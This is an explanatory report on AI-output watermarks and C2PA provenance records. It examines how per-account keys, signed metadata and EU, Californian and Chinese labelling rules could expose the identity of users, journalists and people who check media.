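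The results also don't show that outsiders could do this to Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, even if those services used per-account keys. Their watermarks are designed to leave word probabilities unchanged on average across all keys, but a fixed key can still favor some words. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical paper on textGrain, gave a simplified example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but each key always shifts the chance in the same direction in that context.

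Such a preference is harder to learn than KGW's because SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, and any particular sequence of four rarely recurs. Aremu and colleagues expect watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities to reveal less to outsiders, but they have not tested this. Preserving the probabilities would make no difference to an internal observer.

### When 97% accuracy is misleading

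Unmasking a particular writer is a narrower task than sorting outputs among 16 accounts. Aremu and colleagues trained a KGW classifier to recognise one target account and tested it on 100 of the target's texts and 1,500 from the other 15 accounts. It recognised all 100 and wrongly assigned 48 of the others to the target, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Its overall accuracy was 97.0%, but always answering "not the target" would have been right 93.75% of the time.

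Even in this test, where one text in 16 came from the target, only about 68% of the texts the classifier flagged (100 of 148) were the target's. On a real platform, the target's share would usually be much smaller. If it were one in a thousand, then among 100,000 texts the classifier would find all 100 of the target's but wrongly flag about 3,200 of the other 99,900, so only 3% of the flagged texts would be the target's. If it were one in ten thousand, about 0.3% of them would be.

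An observer could do better by looking at several texts together. If an anonymous blog had three posts and the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging all three would be about one in 30,000. But the errors may well be correlated, since another account's key could produce habits like the target's, and the classifier would then repeat its mistake. Aremu and colleagues tested only one text at a time.

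### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026, people began arguing publicly about who might be identifiable from a watermark. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 10 August, when the company updated a help page to explain how it would mark Claude's text and files. GeekWire reported that only 82 of the EU code's roughly 190 signatories, including Anthropic, had signed the section on marking. It also noted that customers had never agreed to the mark, couldn't see it and couldn't turn it off.

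In a longer explanation published on 14 August, Anthropic said that the watermark would appear in future models and would apply worldwide because the company did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Its help page now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

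Nemecek and colleagues describe the reaction as the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking. Thousands of people discussed it online, and the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users objected that the watermark secretly contained identifying information and would enable surveillance. Others complained that it would spoil code, that it was useless because anyone could remove it, or that nobody could ever remove it. Published tests support neither of the last two claims, which contradict each other.

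The suspicion of secret marks had a precedent in 2025, when people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's text. OpenAI said they were a by-product of training. Anthropic said its watermark added no hidden characters. Outsiders can check this claim by inspecting the text, and those who did found nothing that contradicted it.

Some people feared a different kind of exposure, that the watermark would be a "scarlet letter" on anyone who uses AI. Bergmann's IBM article *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (2026) describes this fear and argues that the watermark doesn't work that way. However, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that the mark may turn up in text that a person wrote and Claude only translated or formatted. If that person signs the text, even a watermark with one key for all customers can reveal that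 they probably used Claude, though their name comes from the signature and not the watermark.

Anthropic responded to the surveillance claim by saying that nothing in the watermark "or its key" reveals anything about the user. That alone would not rule out a separate key for each account, because a random key identifies its owner only to someone who has a list matching keys to accounts. But Anthropic also says that nobody can trace the watermark to a specific person, organisation or chat, and it refers to "our key" in the singular. If these statements are accurate, Anthropic does not give each customer a separate key. In these statements, it does not say how many keys exist, whether it replaces them, or who can use them.

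### Why outsiders can't settle it

The published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about the user, but a provider could still trace users by applying the same method with a different key for each customer. Nemecek and colleagues write that no external test can reveal whether a provider does this, so users can't prove that they are being traced and Anthropic can't prove that they aren't.

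Aremu and colleagues' classifiers succeeded with separate keys and failed with a shared one, which suggests a way to test whether a provider gives each account its own key. A researcher could open twenty accounts, put the same prompts to each thousands of times, and check whether a classifier can tell the accounts apart. With SynthID-Text, they could also check whether repeated answers from one account resemble each other more than answers from different accounts, since a fixed key makes repeated answers more alike.

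A positive result would raise the suspicion that the provider uses per-account keys, although personalised settings or different versions of the model might also explain it. A negative result would prove very little. The effect might be too small to find, or the software might vary its random choices in a way that hides it. The provider might also give separate keys only to selected customers, none of whom were in the test. Outsiders might therefore catch a provider that used per-account keys carelessly, but they could not confirm that a provider doesn't use them.

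Wider access to detectors wouldn't answer the question either. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, police and some researchers, educational organisations and businesses. Anthropic says it plans to widen access. Its free public tool checks files but not text (Anthropic, *Check if a file was made with Claude*). In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) wrote on 20 November that most people still had no way to test for the text watermark.

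OpenAI's text detector, which is open only to vetted researchers and organisations, reports only whether it found OpenAI's watermark. According to 樊, it does not trace the user or disclose prompts and conversations. Such a limit restricts what the people running a check can learn, but it does not show whether the provider uses one key or many. A service could search a million account keys, find the matching customer, and still return only "watermark found", the same answer it would give if it had one key.

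Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for independent audits of the keys. An auditor would have to establish how many keys exist, whether customers share them, how the provider replaces them and who holds them. Auditors already examine key management in other security-critical systems, but no accredited body does so for AI watermarks, and the provider would decide whether to grant access. Audits would have to be repeated, because a provider can change how it assigns keys without visibly changing the text.

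## What do signed file records reveal about the people who make and check media?

Anyone can read Content Credentials, unlike text watermarks. In an AI-generated picture, they may contain little more than a company's name. But the same format can hold the name of the person who made the file, the camera they used, and the time and place.

### How a file gets its record

To create a signed record, or manifest, for a picture, an AI image generator first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that an AI system created it. It also computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. This step, called hard binding, ties the record to that file. The generator then writes a claim, which lists the assertions and describes the tool that built the record. Each manifest has exactly one claim, according to slides from LF Decentralized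 Trust (2025). Finally, the generator signs the claim with its company's private key and adds a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the key's owner.

To check the file, a reader's software recomputes the hashes. If someone has altered the picture or an assertion, the hashes no longer match. A forger could replace the hashes as well, but that would break the signature, and signing the record again would require a different key with a different certificate. The software also checks whether the authority behind the certificate is on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases all trust decisions on the identity of the signer.

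A valid signature shows who vouched for a file's assertions, not that they are true. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 technical review by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, describes researchers who attached valid credentials to forged images of driving licences and pregnancy tests. One of C2PA's drafters replied that most such tests had exposed faults in particular products, not in the specification. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a security analysis, still advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence.

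Signed file records work well when they only need to name the AI provider, because every customer's picture can carry the same company certificate. But each record also contains a hash that is unique to the file. A provider that stored each hash with the account that requested the picture could use the record to look up the customer in its own log.

*Provenance Without Surveillance*, a conference talk by three Meta engineers (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), separates AI-assisted edits of real footage from fully synthetic content because the privacy risks differ. A C2PA record can list the files used to make a new one, called "ingredients". Adobe's video editor Premiere includes the credentials of all the source files in the finished video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph, the new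 file could therefore name the AI company and also contain whatever the camera recorded.

### From the tool to the person

According to World Privacy Forum, a photo's record can include latitude, longitude and altitude, the make of the camera and lens, the areas that someone cropped out, and even a map of how far each pixel was from the camera. The video software company Avid (2025) estimates that the record of a simple image might run to 14 pages, and that of a video made from a dozen clips to nearly 100, which is more than most people would read before sending a file.

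The designers saw the risk to anonymity early. A 2020 white paper from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led forerunner of C2PA, described a system that did not require a lasting identity and let people remove their location, as WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) noted with approval. Early versions of the C2PA specification did include assertions about identified humans. Version 2.0 removed them in January 2024 so that the core record would describe how a file was made rather than who made it. The new default trust list was meant for "certificates issued to hardware and software", as quoted in IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025).

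 The list therefore covers tools, not people.

A month later, a new body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the work on identity. It wrote an optional identity assertion that software can add to a C2PA record. As the World Privacy Forum describes it, a type of company called an identity claims aggregator collects proof of who a creator is from other services, such as social media sites and ID-checking firms. The aggregator verifies each proof and either keeps it or retains access to it. When the creator makes a file, the aggregator issues a credential for that file alone, with the verified identities and the date of the check.

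Developer documentation from the Content Authenticity Initiative lists the kinds of proof of identity, which include government identity documents, employment, and control of a website or social media account. A name taken from a government document has to match the document, so a creator who uses one can't sign with a pen name. A creator who proves only control of a social media account can still appear under a handle. But an aggregator that has checked both the handle and a passport knows that they belong to the same person.

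Some signed file records are already linked to commercial and government identity systems. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* quotes the software developer Tim Bray, who found such a link in his own credential. Adobe had relied on LinkedIn for his name, LinkedIn had relied on the identity company Clear, and Clear had relied on his government ID. Bray wanted his name on his work, but the same chain would also connect a picture to the government ID of someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

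### Two hypothetical cases

WITNESS, a human rights group that supports people who film abuses, has worked inside the C2PA coalition since it began in 2021. In July 2026, WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which sets out seven invented scenarios. About thirty experts reviewed the report. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces long passages from it, including the two scenarios below. They illustrate how exposure could happen but are not evidence of its frequency.

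In the first, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and exports the clip without checking the credentials. She then sends it to a press freedom organisation abroad, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

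She has not used AI, and the signature has worked as intended. C2PA's user experience guidance tells developers to explain what they collect and to get the creator's consent first, so C2PA could fairly say that the software is at fault. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) point out that this guidance is not binding and that no formal mechanism holds developers to it. They make the point in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, WITNESS's account of its work in the coalition.

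The second case involves people who know the risks. A human rights organisation documents war crimes in a conflict zone and designs its credentials to protect its staff. It gives the footage to a monitoring body, and the footage enters a semi-public record. In safer regions the organisation signs its videos under its own name, which gives it credibility with tribunals. Both sets of files carry the same tool's signature. A hostile state uses a service that indexes credentials to match the tool signature in the conflict footage to the organisation's public archive, then combines the match with what it knows about who works in the area.

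How much this match reveals depends on how many other people there use the tool. If it were the standard camera app on a popular phone, the match would reveal very little. A specialist tool with a few dozen users in the region could leave only one or two plausible organisations. Considering the tool signature alone, people at risk may therefore be safer with ordinary software than with a tool built for them.

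### Patterns and server logs

A set of files can identify someone even if no single file does. WITNESS describes a state that collects an activist photographer's published records over months and maps their movements from times, places and device identifiers. Suppose 50 other people in a city own the same camera model as an anonymous photographer, and each has a one-in-ten chance of attending any given protest. If the photographer's files place them at one protest, about five of the others would also fit the record. With files from three protests, the expected number falls to 0.05, assuming each person decides independently each time. Real protesters often go to the same events, so more would fit, but the number would still shrink quickly.

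Location data from phones has already exposed people's movements. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, got a free sample from a US data broker. The sample covered two weeks of 2025, which was enough to identify people and show where one of his colleagues had been. This data came from advertising, not C2PA, and was probably much denser than the location data in a photographer's published work. But a C2PA record is signed, which gives an observer more reason to trust it.

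The last route is through logs kept outside the file. Signing software may contact one server for a trusted timestamp, another to confirm that a certificate is still valid, and a third to store a copy of the record. Each server can log the device's internet address and the time. A timestamping service doesn't usually need the picture, because it works from a hash, but someone who later obtains both the log and the published file, with its record intact, could match them.

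People who check media without making or publishing it can leave the same kind of trace. If a reader checks a suspicious image with software that sends a request to a remote server, the server's operator can record who checked which image, when, and from roughly where. According to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm whose representative attended the launch, another WITNESS scenario involves someone who is denied a role after only verifying content that a government disliked.

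Checking a signature doesn't have to cause this exposure. The hashes, the signature and a list of trusted authorities can all be on the reader's own device, so the basic check works offline. The software needs a connection to check whether a certificate has been revoked since the last update, or to fetch a record stored elsewhere. A website that asks people to upload a file receives the whole file. WITNESS complains that the specifications require neither consent nor disclosure for these contacts, so a reader may have no way to tell whether a check is local or remote.

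### Does it help that identity is optional?

According to its guidance, C2PA aims for "opt-in" adoption, and people can also redact assertions they don't want to share. For example, a photographer can remove the location from a record and keep the camera details. But redaction has limits, which matter most in the second hypothetical case.

| Part of the record | In a generated picture | In a photograph or film | Can someone redact it? |
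|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | an AI system created it | capture, crops, colour changes | no |
| Capture details | usually none | place, camera, lens | yes |
| Tool and certificate | the AI company | camera maker, app or organisation | no |
| Identity assertion | unnecessary | name, employer, social media account | yes |

The human rights organisation could redact every place and name, and the tool signature would still match, because it is in the signed claim and not in an assertion that can be redacted. The organisation could discard the whole record, but it would lose the evidence of authenticity it wanted for the tribunal. Redaction also leaves a note that someone removed information, usually with the type of information, and it doesn't change copies that other people already have.

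Opting out also has a drawback, since World Privacy Forum found that C2PA treats a missing or broken record as a reason for less trust. The drawback is small today because most content still carries no provenance information, as Castellanos and Santos (2026) observe in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*. If most cameras and newsrooms signed their files, it would grow, and a photographer who wanted to stay anonymous would face more suspicion.

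The harder objection is that governments can require verified identity by law, because the standard permits it. WITNESS writes that a state could make journalists register before their work can carry verified credentials, and that this "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever". In its own harms modelling, which WITNESS led and which covers 38 potential harms, C2PA also warns that governments could issue certificates to all citizens and use them to persecute journalists.

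It's less clear that a stricter standard would stop governments from requiring names in file records. The British printing laws put names on leaflets without any cryptography, and C2PA lets developers invent new kinds of assertion, so a ministry could define its own even if CAWG withdrew the identity extension. But the extension makes such a requirement easier to impose. Once cameras, editing programs and readers all handle verified names, a government only has to make an existing option compulsory, and outsiders will find it hard to tell a compulsory name from a newspaper's voluntary byline.

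The coalition has more power over certificates than over laws. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory proposed an independent body that could recommend revoking the certificates of tools that meet the technical requirements but violate human rights. The proposal was still a concept in June 2025. Revocation would hurt a company that sells cameras worldwide, but it would do little against a state that runs its own trust list, which the specification allows, and orders local platforms to use it.

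Some engineers want to remove the identifying information rather than restrict how it is used. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who needs to prove an affiliation with a news agency without even the agency being able to identify them. This would require techniques such as one-use certificates or zero-knowledge signatures.

### When the record disappears

For now, many people are protected because files easily lose their credentials. Most upload paths strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If the filmmaker had posted her clip on a typical social network, the upload would probably have deleted her name. Uploading a fake would probably also delete the name of the AI company whose tool made it.

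A publisher can do this more selectively. C2PA's implementation guidance acknowledges that a publisher may want to remove all capture and editing details and leave only its own information. The press freedom organisation could therefore publish the clip under its own signature without revealing the filmmaker's identity to the audience. But the organisation, and anyone who intercepted the original, would still have received her name.

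C2PA's designers see the stripping of records from files as a fault to fix. They encourage developers to store a second copy of the record elsewhere and link to it with a watermark in the content, or find it by matching a fingerprint of the image. Few such stores existed when World Privacy Forum finished its research in mid-2025. As they spread, a screenshot could lead back to the full record, including any name in it. That would help trace a fake whose maker was careless, but it could also expose the filmmaker, who doesn't know there is a record to remove. A determined forger can still use a tool that never creates a record.

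## What do the EU and California require a mark to say?

The EU's AI Act only requires a mark to show that AI made or altered the content. California also requires a mark on pictures, video and audio to give the provider's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier. Neither law requires a mark to identify the user. Both limit what companies may reveal or keep about people, but those limits apply mainly to the tools that read marks and much less to the records linked to the marks.

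### The EU's binding duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The article does not require a mark to name the provider or the model, so every AI company could use the same mark and comply, provided it met these standards.

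The duty to mark output began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed that day that the grace period had expired. Regulators can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for not marking its output.

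Some outputs need no mark. Article 50(2) exempts systems that only help with standard editing, and the European Commission's guidelines give examples of such editing. The guidelines also contain a narrow exemption for some outputs that businesses use among themselves or in industry. They are stricter about AI agents, which must disclose whom they are acting for, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, but said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

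### What the voluntary Code adds

The details are in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's page on the Code, signing is voluntary and the Code adds no duties to the Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission has since confirmed the Code as adequate.

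Companies that sign must meet the measures worded with "will", and regulators will monitor whether they do. Measures worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

Signatories will normally put both signed metadata and a watermark in pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. Text of more than 200 tokens must carry a watermark even though detection may be unreliable at that length, as it was in tests by Nemecek and colleagues.

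The compulsory metadata records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. Signatories sign this information and add a timestamp if the system has access to the time. The Code only encourages them to add the names of the company and the system and the time of generation, and permits them to add the model's identifier and version.

In practice, a signatory to the Code will find it hard to stay unnamed. The Code's glossary defines a digital signature as a way to verify the authenticity of the provider, and in a C2PA record the signature comes with a certificate that identifies the signer. The certificate could therefore reveal a company's name even if the company left it out of the metadata, unless someone else signed on its behalf.

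Watermarks also reveal the company, because each signatory to the Code has to offer a detector that shows whether its own system made or altered an item. A match on OpenAI's detector points to OpenAI, even if the watermark contains no name. The law requires only an AI mark, but under the Code, anyone who can use the right detector can also identify the provider.

How easily the public can find that detector depends on a choice that signatories still have to make. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, and Bontcheva and colleagues offer three main ways to do it:

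- A standard access method could route each query to the relevant companies' detectors. The person checking would not need to know where to look, but several companies might receive the item, and their false positives would add up.
- A publicly readable signpost in the content could show which detector to use. If each company ran its own detector, the signpost would identify the provider to everyone.
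- A group of companies could run one detector for all their systems. It could report that AI made an item without revealing whose AI it was.

A signatory can also choose another solution that works about as well. A shared detector would best fit the narrow wording of Article 50(2), while signposts would bring the EU close to California's requirement.

### What the Code keeps out of marks and logs

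The Code discourages companies from putting information about people in metadata, but doesn't forbid it. It only encourages them to add richer metadata that leaves out "privacy-sensitive" information. A company may include such information if it is strictly necessary or if a user asks for it, as long as the company complies with EU data protection law. The Code then recommends putting the information in a separate place in the metadata, which would make it easier to remove a name without losing the AI mark.

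The measure on watermarks has no equivalent clause. It requires a watermark to be imperceptible and hard to separate from the content, but doesn't limit what message the watermark may carry or how many keys a company may use. The Code doesn't rule out hiding an account number in a text, though data protection law would still apply to one. It also requires detection results to include any additional information available in the watermark or metadata. It encourages companies to show fuller results only to some users, but the reason it gives is that too much detail might confuse the public.

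Another measure could preserve personal details already in a file that a customer uploads for an AI system to alter. Signatories will make their best efforts to keep the file's existing "metadata markings". They will also prohibit customers from deliberately removing these markings, with exceptions for legitimate processing such as security audits and research. The listed examples don't include protecting someone's identity. This does little harm if "metadata markings" means only the AI label. But if the term covers a camera's whole signed record, a photographer who uses an AI tool to blur faces at a protest might receive a file that still shows where the photo was taken, and might break the tool's terms by deleting that information.

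The Code is more protective about logs. Signatories may log or fingerprint their outputs to help recognise them later, but this cannot replace a mark. Those that do must limit the log to output data, respect the protection of journalists' sources, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. They must also show users their logging policy and give them control over what is logged and how long it is kept. The Code adds that these provisions create no general commitment to keep prompts or records of users' interactions.

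These rules cover logs that a company builds to recognise its own output. A chatbot's ordinary chat history has a different purpose, so a company could comply fully with the Code and still hold a searchable record of what each customer asked for. General data protection law governs that record, as it did before the AI Act.

### Who may check an item in the EU

The public must be able to check a system's output for free if the public may see that output. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if the detector is expensive to run. But they may not charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups, and no signatory may limit how many requests these users make.

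Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, including police, regulators, researchers and the media, because a weak detector could mislead people. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become standard. Until then, a police officer could check any number of texts, while someone accused of using a chatbot might have no way to check their own. The officer could also download a signed result, which contains a hash of the text and the time of the check and could later serve as evidence.

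The Code partly addresses WITNESS's complaint that checking media may leave a trace. Providers must delete the submitted content immediately after the check and may use it only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. They may keep traffic logs for a limited time for security. These logs could still show who used the detector and when, but not what they checked.

The Code encourages two designs that would reveal less to the provider about what people check. Users could send the detector only a derivative of the item from which nobody can recover the meaning, or the whole detector could run on their own device. Local checking works well for signed metadata. It's harder for a watermark like SynthID-Text, because the software would need the secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could forge the mark, so protecting readers' privacy this way would make it harder to protect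 the provider from forgers.

### What California requires

California has changed its rules twice since passing them. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025, the governor approved AB 853, which postponed the act to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which rewrote the providers' duties with immediate effect.

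The text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires providers, to the extent technically feasible, to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio file that their systems create or alter beyond minor changes such as cropping. The disclosure must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. All of this except the last item was already in the 2024 Act. The requirement doesn't apply to text.

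| What the mark conveys | EU, Article 50(2) | EU Code, for signatories | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made or altered it | required | required | required |
| Provider's name | not required | encouraged | required |
| System's name | not required | encouraged | required, with version |
| Time | not required | required if the system has access to it | required |
| Unique identifier | not required | not required | required |
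| User's identity | not required | discouraged, with exceptions | not required |
| Covers plain text | yes | yes, unless very short | no |

California therefore requires media files to identify the provider, while the EU requires only an AI mark. The chairs of the working group behind the marking part of the EU Code still called the two sets of rules "aligned" in a California State Senate press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (the date in the statute is August 2). The rules are aligned on technology, since one signed record and one watermark could satisfy both. A company that offers an image generator in both places will probably use the same marks everywhere for that reason, so pictures made in Europe will carry the details that California requires.

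The required details can also narrow the search for a user, even though none of them is the user's name. If an image service produces ten million pictures a day and a mark gives the time to the second, about 116 entries in the service's log will match it. If the service produces only a thousand pictures a day, usually just one entry will match. This matters more since SB 1000, because the original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. The new version has no threshold, so even a service with forty customers has to name itself and give the time.

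Even the largest service could use the unique identifier to find the right entry if each output had its own identifier and the service stored that identifier with the account. The Act doesn't define the identifier or say what it should identify. It allows a provider to generate a random number for each picture and never record who received it, but doesn't require this design.

### System data and personal data

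The original Act, as amended by AB 853, divided the information in a file into two categories. "System provenance data" meant information about the device, system or service, or about authenticity, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" meant personal information, or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. A provider had to offer a free public detection tool that showed the system data and withheld the personal data.

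The compulsory identifier was arguably personal provenance data if the provider could look it up in its log and find a customer. The Act would then have required the provider to put the identifier in the file but barred the provider's own tool from displaying it.

AB 853 also excluded anything in a digital signature from personal provenance data. It defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. Under that version, the tool did not have to withhold a photographer's name if it was in a signature.

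SB 1000 deleted the personal category and its exception for signatures. It kept the definition of system data, and it prohibits the tool from showing "personal information" unless the person concerned expressly consents. The company must first warn them that once they export the file, nobody can retract the information from copies in circulation. The Act uses the definition of personal information in section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, which includes information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person. A traceable identifier might therefore still qualify as personal information.

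The larger weakness is that both versions restrict what the provider's tool displays, but not what the file contains. If a C2PA record includes a name that the provider's tool hides, anyone can still see it by opening the record with a different tool.

SB 1000 further limits what providers may do with the information they receive. The original Act barred them from collecting personal information from the detection tool's users, except the contact details of those who opted in, and from retaining personal data found in submitted files. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers now also may not use, sell or share such information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. So if someone submits an anonymous picture to check it, the provider shouldn't use the submission to find out which customer made it.

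Another new clause bars a provider from making access to its AI system depend on a user giving personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". This could matter more for anonymity than any rule about marks, because nothing in the chapter requires a provider to know who its users are. Read literally, the clause would stop an image generator from requiring an email address or phone number, and the trail from a mark would then often end at the provider. The legislature probably didn't intend to ban ordinary registration, since neither the bill's official summary nor its findings mention such a change, and a court might read the clause more narrowly.

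California requires the tool to be open to the public, although providers may impose reasonable limits to protect their systems or prevent malicious use. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's expert access and gives police no special access. Providers that break these rules face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

### When platforms have to keep the marks

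Marks are much less useful when social networks delete them. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will require large platforms to check files for standard provenance data and show users whether a file has any, which AI system or camera made or substantially altered it, and whether a signature is available. The duties apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines that each have more than two million monthly users. SB 1000 leaves these duties in place.

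SB 1000 was partly meant to make providers use marks that platforms would read. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author warned that AB 853 only required platforms to read data that followed widely adopted standards, while the original Act did not require providers to follow those standards. A provider could therefore have marked every picture without any platform showing the mark to users. The disclosure now has to comply with widely recognised standards or be compatible with them.

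From the same date, platforms may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures from files, as far as this is technically feasible. They may still remove personal details that are in neither. But the rule makes no exception for signatures that identify a user. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario could therefore lose the accidental protection that uploads give her today. If her software put her name in a signature, a large platform would have to keep it, and anyone with a copy that still had the record could read her name.

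Two other duties extend the marks beyond hosted AI services. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't place the required disclosures. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state must embed a disclosure by default. Users must be able to include the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The Act doesn't require a location or unique identifier for these recordings, so the required part of a camera's mark reveals less than the required part of an image generator's.

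### The gap over repeated attribution

Experiments by Aremu and colleagues showed that separate keys can reveal which account made an output. They acknowledge that the EU and California rules already protect privacy, but argue that the safeguards should also cover access to attribution. The EU Code regulates detection services, and California regulates what detection tools disclose and retain. Neither specifies who may authorise repeated attribution of one customer's outputs, for what purposes, or whether anyone may keep the list that matches keys to accounts.

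Investigators who obtained, for one fraud case, the detectors and the list of account keys could use them to check hundreds of other texts by the same customer. The EU Code requires the provider's service to delete what people submit to it, but these texts never go through that service. California's limits on the use of personal information also apply only to the public tool, and the Act doesn't cover text.

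Aremu and colleagues argue that a watermark adds to a provider's logs of who requested what, because it travels with the output and works for anyone who has the detectors, whereas the logs stay with the provider. A company that deletes its logs after a month can also still trace an older watermarked text if it kept the keys. A list of a billion 16-byte keys takes up only 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. The Code requires companies to delete logs they keep for recognising outputs, but it has no such rule for lists of keys.

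The paper's criticism of California needs updating because it cites the Act as it stood in early September. SB 1000 now restricts using and sharing, as well as retaining, personal information derived from content submitted to the tool. This closes the gap for those submissions, but not for a provider that collects published pictures and runs a private detector on them.

The EU's general rules on personal data also narrow the gap left by the Code. A list that connects keys to customers is personal data, so a company needs a lawful purpose to keep it and has to delete it when that purpose ends. Those rules don't settle who should approve a series of attributions or how a customer could contest them. Aremu and colleagues want the law to settle both questions.

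All of this matters only if a provider uses account-level keys or messages. Outsiders can't verify whether it does, but EU regulators have a way to find out. When regulators make a reasoned request and need access for their work, the Code requires signatories to open their marking and detection systems to them. A regulator could use that access to ask how many keys exist and who holds them, although its task under Article 50(2) is to check whether marks work, not whether they reveal too much.

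## How do China and India enforce traceability through platforms?

China and India rely much more than the EU on the platforms where people post to enforce traceability. In China, a provider has to number each file its AI system produces, and a platform that recognises a posted file as AI content has to add its own number. Chinese law also requires providers to know who their users are, so a number in a file can lead to a named person. In India, large social networks have to ask users whether a realistic picture, recording or video is synthetic, check the answer, and label synthetic items.

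### One picture, from prompt to post

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Four government bodies issued the main text, the Labelling Measures. They include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to the CAC's explanation, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the aim is to establish what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. A compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the details.

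When someone in China asks Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a picture and downloads it, the picture needs a visible label at its edge or in a corner, with wording such as "AI-generated". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates China's labeling standard in full. The height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 tall.

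Doubao also has to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. It is a line of plain text with seven fields:

| Field | What it holds | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the item, 2 if it may have, 3 if the platform suspects it | provider or platform |
| ContentProducer | provider's name or code | provider |
| ProduceID | provider's unique number for the item | provider |
| ReservedCode1 | optional security data, such as a signature | provider |
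| ContentPropagator | platform's name or code | provider at first, then platform |
| PropagateID | platform's unique number for the item | provider at first, then platform |
| ReservedCode2 | optional security data | platform |

A national standards committee adopted separate rules for the provider codes on 14 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. Providers are usually companies, but the standard also includes individuals who offer an AI service to the public, and their provider identifiers would identify a person.

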